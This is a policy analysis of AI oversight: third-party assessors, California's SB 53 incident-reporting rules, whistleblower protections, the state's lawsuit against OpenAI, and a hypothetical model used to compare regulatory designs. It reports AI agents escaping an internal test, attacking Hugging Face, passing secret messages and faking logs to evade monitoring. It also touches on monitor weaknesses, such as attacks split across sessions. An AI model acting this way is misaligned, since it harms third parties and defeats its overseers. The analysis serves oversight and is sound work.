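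Money is less of a problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. In August, METR announced around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt METR, but it could stop METR from doing its most important work.

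METR's record suggests that these ties have not silenced it. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured assessor would have little reason to publish that disagreement. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR can criticise a decision but cannot reverse it.

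The shortage of experts makes independence harder. People who understand frontier models well enough to find subtle failures have often worked at the companies or have friends there. The same small group also assesses several companies, so a blind spot in METR's methods could affect its assessments of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If another team can repeat a test, readers don't need to place as much trust in the people who ran it first.

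Nobody yet knows how to verify some of the claims that matter most. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, whereas financial auditors have agreed rules for what counts as revenue. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

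Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making the task more manageable by having assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. One of the claims at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute it. Finding no case would support it only to the extent that the monitors and records could have revealed one, and Apollo will need to explain how well they could have done so.

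False assurance is most likely when a company can shorten such a result to "independent experts found no serious problem". Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This is a reasonable defence because readers could then tell whether a team searched widely and found nothing or was not able to look.

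## Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits

Outside assessors mostly work with a developer's consent, but a legal duty to report incidents applies without it, so officials could learn about failures that a company would rather not disclose.

### From an alarm to a lesson

Several steps must happen before anyone outside a company can learn from a failure inside it. A monitor or an employee detects a problem, and staff escalate it to someone with the power to act. The company reports it to the authorities, investigators find the cause, and developers fix it. Reporting laws address the company's report to the authorities, so they achieve little if nobody notices the problem or if the warning never reaches the people who decide what to report.

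The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the sequence can fail. OpenAI staff detected misbehaving agents in May and June, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand how important the warnings were. No law then required OpenAI to report the break-in. METR and Redwood Research investigated on terms that OpenAI set. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

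### The July incident under SB 53

California's SB 53, as enacted, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what is publicly known about what happened in July.

| Definition in SB 53 | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents attacked another company's systems, and no public account reports an injury | No |
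| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no public account describes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there was no reported injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR's findings | Arguably |

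Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The first three definitions in the table support that position, because each requires physical injury or enormous damage. A fall in a company's share price would not count, since the law excludes lost equity value.

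The deception definition is harder to dismiss. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply. Faking logs is also a plausible way to subvert monitoring. The state could still argue that agents looking for the answers to a test did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law leaves undefined. Others could argue that they did, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack.

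Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he gave it more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published the strongest public evidence of deception.

The definitions would also exclude a more obviously dangerous event, the theft of a model's weights, until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier sections, it could make any number of copies before SB 53 required a report.

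### Deadlines and what the state publishes

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Kodama and Chen list the EU Code of Practice's separate deadlines for different kinds of harm.

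| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Theft of weights without injury | No report | A report within five days |
| Contents | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use | The chain of events, root causes, relevant patterns from monitoring, and corrective measures |
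| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

The difference in content matters more than the difference in speed. A Californian report can record an agent's escape without explaining the cause, so another developer could make the same mistake even if it somehow obtained a copy.

On July 20, OpenAI recognised its own models in the attack. If SB 53 had covered the July incident, the company's report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it told the public. If the deadline had run from the June 27 alert, it would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack. New York's 72-hour limit, which starts in 2027, would have expired on June 30 if counted from the same alert. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if the law also covers near misses, which are events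 that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Near misses are far more common than disasters, so officials could receive more reports than they can read. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make as it implements the law. The volume would stay manageable if first notices were a few lines long and only the most serious cases led to a full investigation.

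Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Because so few companies develop frontier models, a description detailed enough to be useful might also reveal which company was involved. If the office publishes only totals to avoid that risk, other developers will learn little beyond the fact that incidents happened.

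### Protection for whistleblowers

The developer judges whether an event qualifies for a report, so employees who disagree may be the only check. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk or has broken the Act. The Act does not list journalists or outside assessors such as METR as recipients.

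Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. They do not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it.

The rules of proof favour an employee who sues for retaliation. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other staff from speaking up.

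Critics of SB 53's whistleblower protections object mainly to who qualifies for them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Kodama and Chen point out that existing California law protects all employees in the state who report a suspected violation of any statute, so "illusion" overstates the problem. The gap in protection concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. For example, an engineer outside the safety team might notice that a test has no monitor. If the developer never promised one, the engineer may have no violation to report and no protection under SB 53 for reporting the danger.

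Even a covered employee could have struggled to use the danger provision in June 2026. Someone alarmed by the message board would have needed grounds to foresee mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the visible problem was agents cheating on a test.

The EU Code's promise is broader. Its signatories agree not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities what they learned about systemic risks through work for the company, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection.

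### OpenAI's proposal and Wiener's reply

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

The proposal would close the most obvious gap, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" helps because it might cover failed attempts. The rest of the definition fits little besides the Hugging Face break-in. It would exclude the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service on July 4, because no third party was involved. It might also exclude an agent that wiped a hospital's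 files without reading them. The malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted to a public software project during a UK government test might not count either, since anyone could already read that project's code.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the earlier bill would have served California better. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident in several ways. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the bill would have let the state start on mandatory audits and duties to prevent losses of control. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

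Wiener has an interest in being proved right, and SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably risky models does not help his case, because it did not apply to training or evaluation, where this incident began. The bill's duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model helps him more. OpenAI did not find and stop the last running version until July 29, and that duty might have exposed the weakness earlier, although nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

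No amendment extending SB 53 in this way had become law by early December. On December 7, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. In *RTFB*, a review of the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally, though he expects it to have technical problems that need fixing. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft, not yet formally introduced, that would override for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development.

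### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as legal bases in its caption. Both are much older than SB 53, which leaves open remedies under other laws.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, also reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to build the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness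 Framework. SB 53 may not bind OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework, which is not the company's designated framework. If the state wins on this point, courts could still hold a company to a voluntary safety promise because it is a statement to the public.

A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity or condition that interferes with the safety, property or comfort of a whole community. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer and force the public to pay for its own protection. OpenAI could argue that it has since changed its practices and that there is nothing left to abate. The state would probably answer that escapes continued after July.

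No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI has conceded some of the underlying facts in its own accounts. Less is therefore in dispute than the complaint's language suggests.

| Allegation | What OpenAI has said publicly | What a court would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing models | It reduced refusals and left out classifiers to measure the models' maximum hacking ability | Whether it also had a good reason to run without monitoring |
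| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw signs from late May, but leaders did not know how significant the message board was | Whether OpenAI made a mistake or knowingly took a risk |
| OpenAI misled the public about monitoring and secure test environments | Its monitors covered many training runs but not these evaluations | What it had promised, and whether the promises were likely to mislead |
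| OpenAI lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing | It has acknowledged dozens of cases besides Hugging Face | What counts as losing control, and how serious each case was |

Bonta says OpenAI admitted the figure of over 80 to the Attorney General's office. The figure counts events but does not measure their harm, and it might include both a brief query to an outside website and an attack lasting days. Nobody outside government can check whether any of these events led to a report under SB 53, because such reports are confidential.

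Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But in OpenAI's published timeline, its staff recognised the models' role after an internal alert and then informed Hugging Face. This conflict needs resolving because it affects the claim that OpenAI's monitoring failed.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and the complaint states that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". The California Attorney General says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The first news reports of the suit, from Headwaters Wire and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), included no reply from OpenAI.

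According to Headwaters Wire, the lawsuit seeks an injunction, the surrender of improper gains, abatement of the nuisance and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions alleged in the Hugging Face attack counted instead, it would be $88 million. Either sum is small for OpenAI. The injunction could have a far greater effect, because a court could order OpenAI to keep particular safeguards in place during tests, which SB 53 does not do.

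### Other authorities

The Federal Trade Commission can also act under an older law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, but a subpoena for such evidence does not establish that a company broke the law.

States have also acted against OpenAI over its products. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit over ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and hid risks from users, including children. Unlike California, which has to show that experiments on unreleased models wronged the public, Florida can point to people who used the product.

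Officials sometimes confuse incidents in internal testing with incidents involving released models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July incident as involving a model that OpenAI had "released". The agents had escaped from an internal test, so laws that take effect at release did not help.

### What liability adds

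Lawsuits can address harms that legislators did not foresee, and they can force a company to produce evidence. SB 53 requires a short statement of what happened, whereas a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and make managers explain under oath why they restarted the tests in early July. METR and Redwood had agreed not to pursue that question. Other developers who could face such questions have a reason to document their decisions and make better ones.

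But liability mostly takes effect after the damage is done. A near miss such as the June 27 alert usually leaves no victim who could sue, even when it reveals the same weakness that later causes a disaster. The largest harms also exceed what any company could pay. If a developer worth $500 billion runs a test with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. The company can lose at most its $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most $500 million. Fear of lawsuits alone would therefore justify spending only a tenth of what the danger warrants on precautions. Compensation also can't help people killed in a pandemic, so isolation, monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run have to be in place before the test begins.

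Liability may also discourage candour. *The Courtesy Regime*, a personal essay from August 2026, points out that nothing obliged OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose the July incident. Three months later, California used OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents against it in a complaint. Lawyers at another company might conclude that their company should search old records less thoroughly, write fewer frank reports and keep outside investigators away.

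There is little evidence yet that fear of lawsuits has led companies to hide incidents. OpenAI disclosed its September escape after Bonta had announced an investigation, although hiding it under such scrutiny would have been risky. Its alleged response to the subpoena suggests that legal pressure can make a company less open. The concern is strongest where disclosure is voluntary, because an honest company then exposes itself to a lawsuit that a secretive one avoids. Mandatory reporting would reduce that disadvantage. Legislators could also bar penalties based solely on a prompt, complete report of a near miss, while keeping full liability for actual harm and for concealment. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but gives developers no such protection from penalties.

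## Combining public reporting with internal requirements

California has begun trying to combine public disclosure requirements with requirements for companies' internal processes. Recommendations the Governor published in November 2026 call for independent testing, state-set safety standards, and verified plans for containing a dangerous model. AB 1, the bill that followed in December, would keep SB 53's published frameworks and add embedded evaluators and what Mowshowitz calls "actual enforcement". PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent auditors stationed at the companies.

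Adding more duties will not help much if they do not connect to each other. For example, a test is of little use if nobody has to act on the result, and an auditor can't check a decision that nobody recorded.

### How the parts connect

A combined law needs seven parts, each of which produces something that the next one uses.

| Part | What it provides | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
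| Written trigger | A fixed occasion for testing, such as a score on a short hacking test | Staff test when the schedule allows, and a model drifts into internal use unassessed |
| Required test | A result that someone has to act on | The company can truthfully say it knows of no danger because it has not looked |
| Named decision-maker | A clear yes or no, with conditions | An alarming result passes between teams while work continues |
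| Safeguard with evidence | A claim that others can check, such as the share of staged attacks a monitor catches | The company adds a filter and assumes that it works |
| Record | The material for checking the claim | An assessor has to rely on people's memories |
| Independent check | A judgment from someone other than the company | Readers can't tell a safe model from an easy test |
| Public summary | Evidence for customers, rival developers and legislators | The company and its regulator can settle on a weak standard without anyone else noticing |

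SB 53 requires the public summary but lets the company choose most of the steps that precede it. Developers have not always made up for this voluntarily. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

CSIS also found that many of the laws and codes it compared do not require a company to appoint a senior person to oversee its safety framework. It suspects that policymakers were reluctant to impose personal accountability and that industry resisted. But appointing someone is not enough by itself because, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, the trigger also has to get the warning to the person who decides.

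The record should include reasons as well as results. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends documenting each trade-off a company makes about risk and the reason for it. The paper cites research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, organisations in Japan's nuclear industry engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally following procedure. A manager who has to write "the monitor misses attacks spread over several sessions, and we accept this because…" will find it harder to overlook the problem.

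### One model under three kinds of law

Suppose Juniper's developer runs a short hacking test of 100 tasks at fixed points during training and has set a score of 20 as its written trigger. On March 2, the half-trained Juniper completes 26 tasks.

Under a combined law, the developer has five days to notify the regulator. The developer then runs a full capability evaluation of Juniper in a sealed and monitored environment, with refusals switched off, and the model completes 48 tasks. The safety framework names the head of security as the decision-maker. She lets training continue but bars staff from using Juniper until the company has tested its in-house monitor.

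Testers stage 200 attacks in which they instruct Juniper to steal passwords or disable logging without attracting attention. The monitor catches 170. Most of the 30 missed attacks are spread over several sessions, so engineers change the monitor to compare sessions. It then catches 192 of 200 new attacks. An outside assessor repeats a sample of these and gets a similar result. Internal use starts on April 6 with narrow permissions.

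By June the company wants to put Juniper into a chatbot that only answers questions and a coding agent that can run programs and reach the internet. Both products use the same filter. Skilled testers get forbidden help in 2 percent of their attempts on the chatbot but in 14 percent on the coding agent, where they can split a request across several files. The head of security approves the chatbot for June 15. She holds back the agent until engineers restrict its network access and improve the filter, which brings the rate down to 3 percent. The agent launches on July 20, five weeks late.

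The table shows how the same events could unfold under other laws. The disclosure law requires a published framework, a report at each release and a confidential summary every three months, with the next due on April 30. The process law requires the internal work but no reports.

| Subject | Disclosure duties alone | Process duties alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper passes the trigger in March | The company need not have tested at all | The company must run the full test and make a decision | The same, and the regulator hears by March 7 |
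| Staff want to use Juniper | They can start immediately | They wait until the monitor passes its test | They also wait for the assessor's check |
| The two products are ready in June | Both can launch with a report | The agent waits if the company judges its safeguards too weak | The same, but an assessor can dispute the company's judgment |
| What the regulator learns | A short summary on April 30, if there was a test to summarise | Only what it finds if it inspects | The early notice, the full record and the assessor's findings |
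| What the public learns | A summary on June 15, 105 days after Juniper passed the trigger | Nothing | The results for each product, the reason for the delay and the assessor's opinion |
| The company cuts corners | It breaks no rule if it describes its work accurately | It breaks the law, but probably nobody notices | It breaks the law and leaves a gap in the record |

SB 53 does somewhat better than the approach in the disclosure column because it makes companies follow their own frameworks. The EU Code is closer to the combined column, though companies give much more of the information to the regulator than to the public.

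This example makes the combined law look better than it is because everyone in it does their job. Nothing in the seven parts would have forbidden the head of security from approving the coding agent at 14 percent. She would have had to give a regulator her reasons in writing, which might have changed her mind. A law meant to prevent the release even if she approved it would need a limit on acceptable risk or an official with the power to intervene.

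Support for such a power has grown quickly. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, found that shutdown requirements had "lost traction" and were absent from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Five months later, California's recommendations included letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CSIS expects the case for legally required restraint to strengthen. It notes that Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public, but that no authority could have compelled this decision and another company might have decided differently.

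### Who should see what

Some of the evidence in a combined system would help attackers or rivals, so the law has to specify which evidence to make public and which to keep confidential. The division below gives the public enough information to judge the company's conduct and assessors enough to check it.

| Who should see it | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Triggers, and what the company must do when a model reaches one | Outsiders can't notice a broken promise without knowing what it was |
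| The public | Main test results, with the time testers spent and the safeguards they switched off | A score means little without the conditions, and neither tells an attacker how to succeed |
| The public | The share of changes to the training pipeline that people review | It shows how much work the company has handed to AI without revealing the work itself |
| The public | The assessor's conclusion, and any access the company refused | Readers need to know how far the assessor could look |
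| Regulator and assessor only | Test tasks and transcripts of successful attacks | An assessor needs them to repeat the test, but they would teach attackers |
| Regulator and assessor only | How monitors work and what they miss | A misaligned model or a thief could use the details to avoid detection |
| Regulator and assessor only | Early notice that an unreleased model has passed a trigger | Officials may need to act, while rivals might respond by speeding up |
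| Regulator and assessor only | The decision-maker's written reasons | They often reveal weaknesses, and managers may be franker if the public won't read them |
| Inside the company | Model weights and working attack code | Every copy is another chance of theft. Assessors can examine them on company premises |
| Inside the company | Customers' conversations and personal data | Publication would harm the customers. Assessors can use samples with the names removed |
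| Inside the company | Informal notes and early drafts | Staff need room to speculate, but the company should keep the notes in case of an investigation |

Some of these items should become public as they age. The monitor's weakness with attacks spread over several sessions is sensitive in March, but once the developer has fixed it, other companies could use a general description of it to check their own monitors. The law could set a date for publishing such findings and make the company justify any further delay, since companies otherwise have little reason to revisit a redaction.

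### Where the implementation proposals disagree

Proposals differ over how much detail the state should require. Singer and colleagues would leave the design of risk management to companies, whereas California's recommendations would have the state set the baseline. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), offers a middle option in which standards could identify the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments and turn some of them into minimum safety measures.

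ARI's approach would bring careless developers closer to careful ones without asking officials to invent methods. But companies would know their promises might become law, which would give them another reason to promise little. A regulator could reduce this problem by looking at what companies do as well as what they promise, though it would need to see their records.

People also disagree about who should update the rules. ARI thinks that California's Legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, can keep SB 53 current, but that Congress might take years to amend a federal law even when people agree it needs changing. ARI therefore wants a federal agency that can change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they report. AB 1 is evidence for ARI's view of California. Lawmakers introduced the bill, which would cut the computing threshold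 tenfold to 10²⁵ operations, less than 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53.

Any fixed threshold will miss some models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CSIS suggests that US lawmakers consider letting officials designate particular models, as the EU's AI Office can. Designation is more accurate than a threshold if officials know about the model, so it works better for released models than for models a company keeps in-house.

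The third disagreement is over who should do the checking. California relies heavily on private organisations. Two laws from September 2026 create a framework for certifying independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (AB 1405). State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls the certification framework the first in the nation, although CSIS had already reported that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted the verification model. A proposed California initiative, summarised by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would give more of the work to a public commission. Companies would support the commission through fees and annual assessments, and it would review their protection plans, certify them each year and revise the certifications as better practices appeared.

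Private verifiers can probably hire specialists faster than a new agency can, but they have no authority to stop anything and may depend on developers for business. They also need some protection. CSIS warns that the duties and possible penalties that Illinois and Michigan would place on evaluators might deter independent researchers from taking part. It is probably best for private teams to run most tests and for a small public staff to repeat some of them, check the verifiers and make the legally binding decisions.

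### Cost, hardening and secrecy

Critics already consider disclosure expensive. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warns that SB 53's reports could impose heavy compliance burdens. Brookings replies that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. That reply is weaker for a combined law, because it adds outside assessments and can delay products.

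If the added work cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million but only 0.1 percent from one earning $20 billion. Delay could cost more than the paperwork. If Juniper's coding agent would have earned $10 million a week, the five-week wait cost $50 million. That loss is reasonable if the time was spent repairing a filter that failed one time in seven, but not if it was spent waiting for an assessor. The law should therefore give assessors deadlines and let a release go ahead under temporary limits if an assessor misses the deadline.

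Kierans and colleagues argue that aviation's strict rules on documentation and outside validation have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. Aviation shows that a heavily documented industry can innovate, but they do not measure how it would have developed under lighter rules. Aviation authorities also have decades of crashes to learn from, while AI regulators would have much less experience to guide their choice of tests.

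That inexperience is why some people object that early standards will become hard to change. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that fixed Juniper's trigger at 20 tasks could be useless within a year, either because every new model passed it or because developers had trained their models on the test.

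But disclosure laws can also become hard to change. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect" after SB 53, as bills in New York and Massachusetts moved towards that law's lighter requirements. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the seven parts in the statute and the specific tests in guidance. The guidance would expire every 12 months unless officials renewed it, so someone would have to defend an old test to keep it.

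A legal minimum may also encourage companies to do no more than it requires. Liability partly addresses this problem. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a US court found a tugboat operator at fault for not having a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one. The court judged the operator by what was reasonable, so an AI developer could not safely assume that matching its rivals was enough.

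R Street also fears that detailed reports will expose trade secrets or security flaws. Keeping attack transcripts and monitor designs out of public reports reduces much of this risk, but confidential copies can also leak. Thieves have already stolen an access key from METR. Regulators should read the most sensitive material at the company where possible and keep only what they need to justify their decisions. This slows their work, and the company must be legally required to preserve the originals.

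### Weak regulators, conflicting states and Congress

A weak regulator could make a combined law worse than plain disclosure, because the public might trust an official approval that the company had not earned. Good public summaries offer some protection, since outsiders can spot errors that officials missed, such as the inclusion of walruses in BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, where none live.

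The regulator may need fewer people than the objection assumes if it closely checks only a sample of notices. Suppose five developers each send 20 trigger notices a year, and officials examine one in five closely. If two specialists spend four weeks on each case, the 20 cases take 160 person-weeks, or about three and a half full-time specialists. The agency would need other staff to read the remaining notices, handle emergencies and take companies to court. But finding a few excellent specialists and paying them enough to turn down a developer's offer may be harder than funding a large office.

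A developer can comply with most of the differing state requirements at once, although companies also complain that the rules conflict. For example, reporting an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The main problem is duplicated work. If Illinois requires an annual audit and Massachusetts adopts evaluations every 120 days, several teams may ask for the same evidence. States could reduce this by accepting one shared record and recognising each other's approved assessors. Differences in scope are harder to reconcile. CSIS found that governments disagree about which models and harms to cover, and AB 1's lower threshold would restore a difference from New York's law that lawmakers had only just removed.

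Congress could remove these differences by overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

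Federal pre-emption is a reason to doubt that a state's combined law will last, but it is not an argument against combining the duties, since the federal draft also joins public frameworks to outside checks. One national system would also spare companies duplicate audits. But Congress could block the states and then fail to update its own law, and three years is a long time when developers release new models every few months. A pre-emption clause would be much safer if it took effect only once a federal agency had the staff and power to revise the rules.

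*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's plan as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would let states demand more. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think a federal standard could follow. States that legislate in the meantime can make a later move to a federal standard easier by using records and test formats that a federal agency could adopt.

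### When disclosure alone is the better choice

Requiring only disclosure makes sense when nobody knows what to test. OpenAI sets no capability tiers for harmful manipulation, and a mandatory score for it would probably seem more precise than it is. Requiring companies to publish what they tried, including what failed, would produce more useful evidence.

It also suits smaller developers whose models pose little catastrophic risk. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for its narrow scope. If audits were required, a start-up might have to spend money on auditors that would otherwise pay its only two safety engineers. The exemption from audits should end if the start-up's model passes a serious trigger, because a small company's model can still be dangerous.

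A state with no competent regulator should also begin with disclosure while it hires staff and sets a date for stronger duties. Published failure rates may push companies to improve without a required process when customers suffer the harm themselves and can recognise it, such as when a coding agent deletes their files.

None of these conditions applies to Juniper after March 2. Developers have usable hacking tests, the likely victims are strangers, and outsiders can't see what the model does inside the company.
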